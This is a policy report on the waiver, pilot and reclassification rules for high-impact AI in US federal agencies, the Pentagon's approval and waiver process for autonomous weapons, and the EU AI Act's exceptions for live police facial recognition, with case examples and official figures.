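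AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to public services. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, benefits decisions and federal hiring.

Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep humans responsible for its use. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal to a human, and users and the public must be able to comment.

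### How a waiver works

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system on either of two grounds. The first is that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, an agency might argue that months of testing would leave a valley without a flood-warning tool during the rainy season. The second is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB does not define "unacceptable" or "critical", so the second ground leaves more room for judgement.

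The officer must consult other relevant officials, base the decision on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting, and put the decision in writing. Nobody lower in the agency can make the decision. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers, reassess each one if the conditions of use change significantly, and report the reasons and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. Waivers do not need OMB's approval.

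A waiver has no fixed end date, but the officer must certify every year that it is still valid and can revoke it at any time. Annual certification is weaker than the one-year limit on waivers in the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI suppliers, because an officer can certify an old waiver without justifying it again.

Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* set 3 April 2026 as the deadline. For systems that an agency may lawfully leave out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI systems, but it must report waivers, because only the intelligence agencies are excused from doing so.

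Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and keeps a record of them. The agency must still let people choose whether to take part where possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no limit on months or participants, so a pilot could affect many people before the agency has to treat it as a full deployment.

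### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10 (OMB, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). M-24-10 covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which the Trump administration merged into a single "high-impact" category. Both memorandums let agencies decide that a system on the presumed list does not meet the definition, a decision this section calls a reclassification.

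| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a waiver | Greater overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same |
| Extensions | Up to one year, granted by OMB, not renewable | None |
| Yearly certification | Waivers and reclassifications | Waivers |
| Report to OMB | Waivers and reclassifications, within 30 days | Waivers within 30 days, reclassifications on request |
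| Public summary with reasons | Waivers and reclassifications | The same |
| Who may reclassify | The chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official" |
| Pilots in real-world use | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |

OMB's 2025 rules kept the 2024 wording of both grounds for a waiver, though Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, describes the 2025 standard as broader and more permissive. The 2024 rules had an additional ground, which let an officer waive the right to opt out of AI in favour of a human if the human alternative would be less fair or if opting out would cause the agency undue hardship. The 2025 rules have no general right to opt out, so officers no longer need to waive it.

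OMB loosened the rules on reclassification much more. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could reclassify a system, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system in its setting. Since 2025, another official has been able to do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, but it does not need their approval.

OMB's instructions are inconsistent about whether agencies must report reclassifications. A summary table at the end of M-25-21 includes them among the decisions that agencies must report to OMB, but the section it cites covers only waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered reclassifications, extensions and waivers, but the corresponding section of the 2025 guidance covers only waivers.

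### The extensions of 2024

Agencies used extensions heavily while extensions were available. MeriTalk reported that 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the first published version of the 2024 inventory received up to another year to comply. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies most often needed more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments, and reducing newly discovered risks. When reviewing extension requests, OMB considered why the agency was late, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt critical services.

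Extensions for about nine in ten systems suggest that the deadline was unrealistic or that OMB was reluctant to enforce it. But an agency at least had to persuade someone outside the agency and present a plan for full compliance. The one-year extensions were also supposed to be final.

Agencies gained still more time when OMB replaced its memorandum in April 2025. The longest extensions under the old rules would have ended on 1 December 2025, but OMB gave every agency a year to meet the new rules, which moved the deadline to April 2026. An agency that had promised to finish an impact assessment by December could therefore delay it until April without seeking approval.

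### One official with two jobs

Chief AI officers are supposed to promote AI as well as control it. OMB tells agencies to appoint one to "champion their agency's AI goals" and remove bureaucratic bottlenecks. The same officer decides whether a safeguard is an unacceptable impediment. An officer who has promised the agency's leaders a new system by summer may be quick to judge a late review an unacceptable impediment.

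The conflict predates the Trump administration. In 2024, OMB made the same officer responsible for advocating for AI within the agency, removing barriers to its use and granting waivers.

Making one officer responsible for both AI adoption and waivers has advantages. The officer should understand the system better than a lawyer or budget official would, and will share the blame if a badly tested tool harms people. The ban on delegation also stops project managers from granting themselves waivers. An officer with no responsibility for adoption might refuse every waiver, even when a safeguard did more harm than good.

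But the chief AI officer's knowledge would be useful even if someone else also had to approve a waiver. Large agencies have AI governance boards that must include officials responsible for privacy and civil rights. The chief AI officer is the vice-chair, and OMB does not require the board to approve waivers. Langevin reports that the General Services Administration, which manages government property and purchasing, sends waiver requests to both its board and its chief AI officer. This is better, although the officer also helps to chair that board.

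Some officers have their own staff and technical expertise, while others are temporary appointees or combine the role with an unrelated job. An officer with little time and no specialists may have to rely on the project team's account of why a safeguard is impractical.

### The waiver at Los Alamos

The Department of Energy issued one of the few waivers on record. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes an AI tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. In the independent review part of its inventory, the department wrote that its chief AI officer "has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB".

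The waiver covers only the independent review. FedScoop does not report the reason for the waiver or its duration. Under OMB's rules, a waiver continues until the officer revokes it, subject to yearly certification. The rules also required the department to publish its justification by 3 April.

This case does not seem to meet either ground. A colleague's review would probably not make a document search more dangerous, and a short delay would not obviously impede a critical operation. The department also classifies the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

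The entry may be a mistake. Independent review is a multiple-choice question in the inventory, and FedScoop found that a few other agencies list a waiver as a possible answer without using it. Someone at Energy may have chosen the answer that seemed closest to "we did not do this". Or the department may have voluntarily applied the safeguards to a low-risk tool and recorded the one it skipped. Either way, the entry provides little evidence of how an officer would handle a dangerous system.

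Agencies described how they expected to handle waivers in their plans for complying with M-25-21. The Department of Homeland Security requires a written risk assessment and a yearly re-evaluation, according to Langevin. The Department of Labor expected to grant no waivers. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, also expected to grant none, though it was still writing a procedure for granting, denying and revoking them. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

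### The figures after the deadline

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies disclosed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classified 12 per cent of them, roughly 430, as high-impact. In 2024, the comparable share was about 16 per cent, or roughly 340 of the 2,133 uses counted in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The number of uses subject to safeguards therefore grew, but more slowly than the total.

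Part of the fall in the high-impact share comes from a change in NASA's reporting. NASA listed 425 uses for 2025, up from 18, because it began to include research projects, and it considers only one of the 425 high-impact. Without NASA, the government's high-impact share for 2025 would be between 13 and 14 per cent.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they decided were not, about one for every four uses that remained high-impact. By comparison, there were at most a handful of waivers. No agency had an extension, since the 2025 rules do not offer them.

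FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard information for all 90 of its high-impact systems in service, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review and monitoring plans as unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency's only high-impact system in service did not yet meet all the requirements.

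The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not answered FedScoop or updated their inventories. By then, the memorandum required any high-impact system without the required safeguards to have a waiver or be out of service. Without updated inventories, the public could not tell whether these departments had complied.

The inventories rely on agencies' descriptions of their own systems, and no outside audit of the waivers appears to have been published. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed OMB's AI guidance in March 2026 but concentrated on privacy. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that GAO found OMB had fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges experts had identified. One gap was guidance on how to audit systems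 that process sensitive information.

### Reclassification instead of a waiver

If an agency has not finished the independent review of a high-impact system, a waiver would excuse it from the review but leave the testing, monitoring and appeals requirements in place. The chief AI officer would have to justify the waiver to OMB and certify it every year. If an official instead concludes that the system's output is not a principal basis for any decision, none of the safeguards is mandatory any longer. The agency should still publish its reasons, but it has to send them to OMB only on request and never has to certify them again.

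Some reclassifications are reasonable. In April the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a system that manages records. If employees use these tools to draft e-mails and find files, a full impact assessment with an appeals process would achieve little.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 23 per cent at Homeland Security and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. One of the systems it reclassified, built with Palantir, had been listed as safety-impacting in 2024. The system reads notices about children whom border officials have separated from their parents, extracts details about the parents, and checks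 whether required information is missing.

The department now argues that the tool only extracts key facts and is not a principal basis for a decision. It is true that the software does not decide where a child will live, but if it wrongly marks a notice as complete, staff may never ask for the missing information about a parent. OMB warns that AI can create risks when it performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action". A test based on whether the AI makes a decision can easily miss this kind of harm.

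Another of the department's tools helps with a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from its care. According to the 2024 inventory, the tool would recommend which reports to handle first. The closest entry for 2025 mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete. The inventory does not show whether the department removed the ranking or only changed the description. If it removed the ranking, the tool is less risky and may deserve its lower classification. If it only changed the description, a report about a child in danger could still wait because of the software's recommendation.

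Homeland Security gave a similar reason for a Palantir tool called ELITE. FedScoop quotes the department saying the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". Even an address can have serious consequences if officers use it to decide which home to visit.

Agencies can also remove public information about a system when they reclassify it. In July, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had lowered the risk classification of a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted previously published information about its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that "the file gets thinner" when the department lowers its estimate of a system's risk.

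OMB's form may be partly responsible. It requires information about safeguards only for high-impact systems in full service, so an agency that removes a system's high-impact label no longer has to fill in those fields. The form also has no field for explaining a reclassification, though some agencies give a reason anyway. OMB could fix both problems by keeping the old answers visible and requiring an explanation for every downgrade.

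Moving a system back to pilot status can have the same effect. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did this with a tool that captures and analyses licence plates, although the Department of Homeland Security had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The agency also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". It may have actually reduced its use of the tool, but it published no explanation.

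Reviews can also lead to stricter treatment. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and published information about its safeguards. Bowman took this as evidence that reclassification can work. But the agency described an appeals process as not applicable, although he pointed out that the tool could contribute to someone's detention or keep them from travelling.

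### Reclassifying a whole field

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised every agency on how to classify AI used in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, in OPM's view, most AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and measure hiring performance is not high-impact. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had classified its résumé-screening tool as high-impact before retiring it earlier in the year.

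OPM argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Under OMB's rules, a system can be high-impact even with human oversight. OPM responds that oversight alone is not enough, and that the official's own review must supply the justification for the decision.

This standard is demanding if officials follow it. For example, when software ranks 400 applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 20 files, the manager may independently justify the final choice, but the other 380 people lose their chance mainly because of the ranking. To meet OPM's standard for them, someone would have to review their files too, which would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

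OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Unnecessary assessments take time, and a spelling check on a job advertisement does not need an appeals process. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to including tools that assess and recommend individual candidates. A recommendation can strongly influence who gets the job even if a human makes the final decision.

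The dispute is over the words "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would extend coverage to résumé rankings and the records of separated children, but also to many ordinary search tools, so agencies might need far more waivers. Still, an officer would have to explain each waiver to OMB, and the remaining safeguards would stay in force.

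### National security systems

Neither OMB memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued separate rules for these systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework banned some uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other high-impact uses required safeguards similar to OMB's. A chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in writing but could not waive the bans.

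In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the framework, but this did not automatically cancel the framework. M-25-21 does not settle the framework's status. OMB leaves national security systems to "other policy" and refers agencies to documents that include the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons, but does not mention the framework. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 added rules for many of the same agencies, so the 2024 bans and waiver terms may no longer apply.

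## The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

OMB leaves the rules for AI in weapons to the Pentagon, which has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Under that policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals when the military need is urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that the directive does not ban these weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does.

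### Which weapons need senior review

The latest public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial copy in an online archive, gives the directive's definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than any tank of a certain model.

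Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only objects, not people.
- Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

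The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023 and does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). All four kinds still go through the Pentagon's ordinary weapons reviews. War on the Rocks defends this approach, arguing that the military has used automated defences for bases and ships for decades and that the ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe.

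The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would not need senior approval under it. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which could leave out software that picks targets for a separate weapon to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

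Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require anyone to publish it. An official who describes a system as exempt avoids the review without a waiver, as do federal agencies that reclassify high-impact AI.

### What the approvers must verify

Three officials must agree at each of two stages, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the officials. The table gives the main points they must verify.

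| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The weapon, its controls and the training have demonstrated this |
| Safety | The design limits failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
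| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise the required judgement by deciding where and when to launch the weapon, without anyone having to control it by hand or approve each shot. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the directive makes the standard clear, so two sets of approvers could reach different decisions about the same weapon.

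### One weapon, with and without a waiver

Suppose the Navy wants a drone that circles over a strait, recognises landing craft with its camera and attacks them without an operator's approval. The drone needs senior review because it looks for a type of vessel. If it could attack only a particular flotilla that an officer had selected, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from that review.

On the ordinary route, the Navy sends its request to the Pentagon's policy office before formal development begins. The three approvers check, among other things, that the drone will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also check that the Navy has considered the danger to fishing boats and ferries. If they approve, the Navy develops and tests the drone.

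If the tests show that the drone sometimes mistakes ferries for landing craft in fog, the Navy has to bring that result to the officials who decide on fielding. Any one of them can withhold approval until the Navy fixes the problem. If the Navy later wants to use the drone against trucks on land, it will probably need both reviews again because the targets and surroundings are new.

If an invasion seemed days away and the Navy wanted the drone immediately, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries could ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. If the deputy secretary agreed, the Navy could field the drone without approval from the usual three officials.

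The rest of the directive still applies. The Navy must design the drone to allow human judgement, test it realistically and train its operators, and commanders must follow the law of war. But the three approvers no longer have to consider the test in the fog. The Navy could decide that fog is rare and send the drone out anyway. The Pentagon's independent testing office might object if it oversees the programme. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

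The 2012 directive expressly barred the deputy secretary from waiving legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, but a separate section that the waiver does not cover requires the military services to review the legality of their weapons. Navy lawyers would therefore still have to review the drone. However, the deputy secretary could waive the rule that they complete this review with the Pentagon's general counsel before approval. The general counsel would keep a broader duty to coordinate significant legal issues, but a waiver could still leave the Navy's lawyers with more of the decision about the Navy's own weapon.

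The directive does not define "urgent military need" or set an end date for waivers, so the Navy's drone could stay in use for years after the invasion threat had passed. It also does not require a written risk assessment or make the military service complete the missed review once the emergency is over. OMB's waivers for civilian agencies require a risk assessment and yearly certification.

### What is known about reviews and waivers

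In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the directive had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The military services may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. The spokesperson's statement covers only the directive's first seven years.

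The Pentagon has disclosed little since then. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) said the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

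*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, quotes an official who said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". But Bloomberg had seen an unpublished targeting doctrine from April, which says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Both may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine discusses the future.

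Reporting requirements should give Congress much more information than the public has. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary has 30 days to explain any change in the directive to the defence committees. He must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver.

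These reports should let committee members count recent waivers. The public has no figures for waivers, requests, approvals or refusals. Members can question officials in private or cut a weapon's funding, but the duty to notify them does not give them a vote on a waiver.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026. The update that President Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it would then have had to tell the defence committees.

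Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has described procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. The 2023 text has no such scale. Whether a weapon needs senior review depends mainly on what it attacks, what kind of force it uses and whether an operator supervises it.

Hegseth's January order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" did not change the directive either, though Liang thinks it implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. Because the directive is internal policy, not law, Hegseth doesn't need new legislation to loosen the review or let other officials waive it. He would only have to report the change to the committees.

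The White House memorandum that ordered the update also cancelled a 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance". That guidance probably includes the Biden administration's framework, which banned removing humans from nuclear decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put a similar limit into law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

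The Senate draft would also write the existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and stop an attack, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive.

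Hegseth has sped up other approvals. On 28 September he signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that he had issued a corrected version. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the original terms. Lawyers should review a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approver does not respond within 30 days, the applicant must tell Hegseth's office.

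Many of these weapons would not need senior review, because they defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision. Requiring a signed explanation for a refusal also lets the applicant respond to the reasons given. But ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for approvals, so a hesitant official may find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the team preparing it will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the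 legislation they want.

The 2023 text would still require senior review even if purchasing became faster. The directive's definition of fielding covers any operational use of a weapon, including a prototype, regardless of how the military bought it. The new command would therefore need approvals or waivers for its attack drones unless the rewritten directive changes that rule.

### Delay and secrecy

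Supporters of faster approval can argue that troops may die while officials study a weapon that could protect them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". AI weapons may also face more delays than older weapons because their software changes often, and a substantial change to the algorithms can require two new approvals.

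It is hard to tell how much delay the review has caused. If no weapon had required review by 2019, the process had not directly delayed any by then, although the prospect of a review may have discouraged services from proposing some. The exemptions already cover many of the weapons that troops need most urgently to defend themselves. War on the Rocks describes the remaining requirements as common sense, and even without them a military would need to know whether its drone could tell a ferry from a landing craft.

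Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. The Pentagon writes the rule, decides whether a need is urgent and can then excuse itself from the review. The later requirement to notify Congress partly addresses this objection, but voters and allied governments still cannot tell how often the Pentagon uses the waiver.

The Pentagon has good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy who learned that the Navy's drone struggled in fog would attack in fog. But it could publish a yearly total of reviews, refusals and waivers, which would reveal far less. It could also make each waiver expire after a few months unless the service completed the review it had skipped. The Navy would get its drone in time for the invasion, and the three officials would still have to consider the ferries in their review.

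## Exceptions in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets common rules for AI in the member states. Unlike the Pentagon's weapons directive, it is law, and lawmakers wrote the exceptions into it. A judge can let police use live facial recognition in public places. A regulator can let an organisation use a high-risk AI system before checks that it meets the Act's requirements are complete. A company can also conclude that its own system is not high-risk, which frees it from most of those requirements.

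The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this law as the first formal set of amendments and gives 27 July as the date it took effect. Lawmakers kept the wording of all three exceptions but postponed the high-risk rules and reduced what companies must disclose when they classify their own systems.

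### Live identification by police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces, voices or other physical features with a database. Since 2 February 2025, *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* has barred police from doing this live in places open to the public, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
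- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of a crime on the Act's list, such as murder or kidnapping, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

Police can use the technology under these exceptions only if their country has first passed a law that says which of the purposes and crimes it accepts. A country may be stricter than the Act or allow no live identification at all. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the police rules rest on the data protection article of an EU treaty. Because of treaty opt-outs, these rules do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

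Where national law permits live identification, police may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must weigh the harm that could occur without the system against the consequences for everyone it scans. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who the system could harm and how the police will limit that harm. The Omnibus postponed the general duty to write such assessments, but not this condition for police. Police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

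A court or an independent administrative authority then has to approve each use in advance, and its decision is binding. It may approve only if the evidence shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, the place and the people sought. The police also notify the national data protection authority and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of each use. Both authorities report to the European Commission every year, including how many requests courts decided and the results. The Commission must publish annual reports based on these figures.

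### The search for an abducted child

Suppose a seven-year-old girl has been missing for two weeks, and a witness reports seeing her with a man at the central station on both Fridays. The police have until next Friday, so they have time to ask a judge for authorisation before using live facial recognition. Their request explains why they expect the girl to return and why officers with a photograph might miss her in the crowd. They ask to use every camera in the city for a month, but the judge could allow only the station's cameras, on Friday afternoon and evening, with only the girl's face in the database.

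The police need a different legal ground to search for the man as well, because he is a suspect and not a victim. Kidnapping is on the Act's list, but national law must also allow live searches for kidnappers. If the system finds a match, the police need other grounds to arrest him, since no decision that harms someone's legal position may rest solely on the system's output.

If the man took the girl from a playground fifteen minutes ago and a neighbour saw them enter the station, the police can start without approval. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, limits this to emergencies that make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first, so a slow court is not enough. The police must request approval within 24 hours and explain why they could not ask sooner.

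Police may also register the system after they start using it, but the Act has no similar exception for the fundamental rights assessment. A force that wants to be ready for a child abduction therefore has to write the assessment before one happens. At that point it can describe the cameras and safeguards, but not the specific crowd it will scan.

If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, the results and the outputs, but they may keep recordings they obtained lawfully under other rules. Even if officers found the girl within the hour, they would still have to ask for approval, and after a refusal they would have to delete a match that prosecutors might have wanted as evidence.

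The 24-hour limit applies to the request, but the Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision. Unless national law sets one, the cameras could keep scanning travellers while the court considers the request. Deleting the data afterwards also does little for a traveller whom officers stopped because of a false match.

### National security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on what the system is used for, so it can cover any organisation. The Omnibus did not change the exclusion.

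A live search for a suspected bomber therefore needs a judge's approval and appears in the annual figures if it is police work, but the Act requires neither if it is purely a national security operation. If an intelligence service later uses the same cameras to catch burglars, the Act applies, but outsiders may never learn which purpose officials had in mind. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to national security operations.

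### Where live identification is allowed

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published a study of police use of remote biometric identification on 30 September 2026. According to FRA's *Data protection privacy and new technologies*, police in a growning number of member states use the technology or are considering it.

Italy's rules took effect in the same week. Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* reports that police may use live facial recognition in public only to prevent specific threats or find missing people. They must create a database for each event, without using images collected from websites, and delete it when the legal time limit expires. These rules would allow the search for the girl, but perhaps not a later search for a kidnapper who had already released her.

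In August, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reported, based on a local radio story, that live facial recognition was due to be in use in Malmö, Sweden, by the autumn.

Germany's parliament voted in July to let the Federal Police use live facial recognition in cases of urgent danger to the state or an individual. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that too few members were present for a final decision, and that the law still needed confirmation after the summer break and approval by the upper house. The Greens questioned its legality, and The Left warned that it could make excessive surveillance seem normal.

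The FRA summary does not include the number of uses courts have approved or refused. Italian figures for a full year cannot exist before autumn 2027. In *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación*, Sánchez Solís (2026) reports that FRA's David Reichel, a co-author of the study, complained of little transparency about which techniques police use and how, though he accepted that some operations need secrecy. FRA also found that some of the seven countries it studied had not yet set up the necessary legal framework or supervisory authorities. Countries without a supervisory authority have nobody who can compile the annual figures.

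### The dispute over the police exceptions

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, called in 2021 for a general ban on recognising people in public by their biometric features. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the Board softened its position two years later but still considered remote identification in public places "highly undesirable". The European Parliament also supported a full ban on live identification in June 2023, but gave it up in negotiations with national governments that December.

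The digital rights group EDRi had warned against this compromise, arguing in *Remote biometric identification* that the governments' position could become a first step towards a legal basis for practices that existing data protection law did not allow. Italy and Germany have since drafted laws around the exceptions, which fits the warning. But EDRi also says that police, other public authorities or companies in most EU countries had already used such systems. Requiring a judge's approval and a defined list of purposes may restrict police more than before in places where they had worked without a specific law.

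Commentators also disagree about how strict the exceptions are. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls them narrow, while Digital Magazin's *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* argues that they work as general clauses. It gives the example of a station with a raised terrorism alert, where the police first judge whether a threat is imminent. A court can reject that judgement, but in an emergency only after the scanning has begun. How strict the exceptions are in practice therefore depends largely on how often courts refuse, which the annual figures can show.

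Before police start using the technology, FRA wants defined purposes, independent oversight and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies and political gatherings. It says its research showed "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine". The agency does not ask for a ban, and it accepts that the technology helps to find missing people. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, argues that public safety and fundamental rights are not opposing goals.

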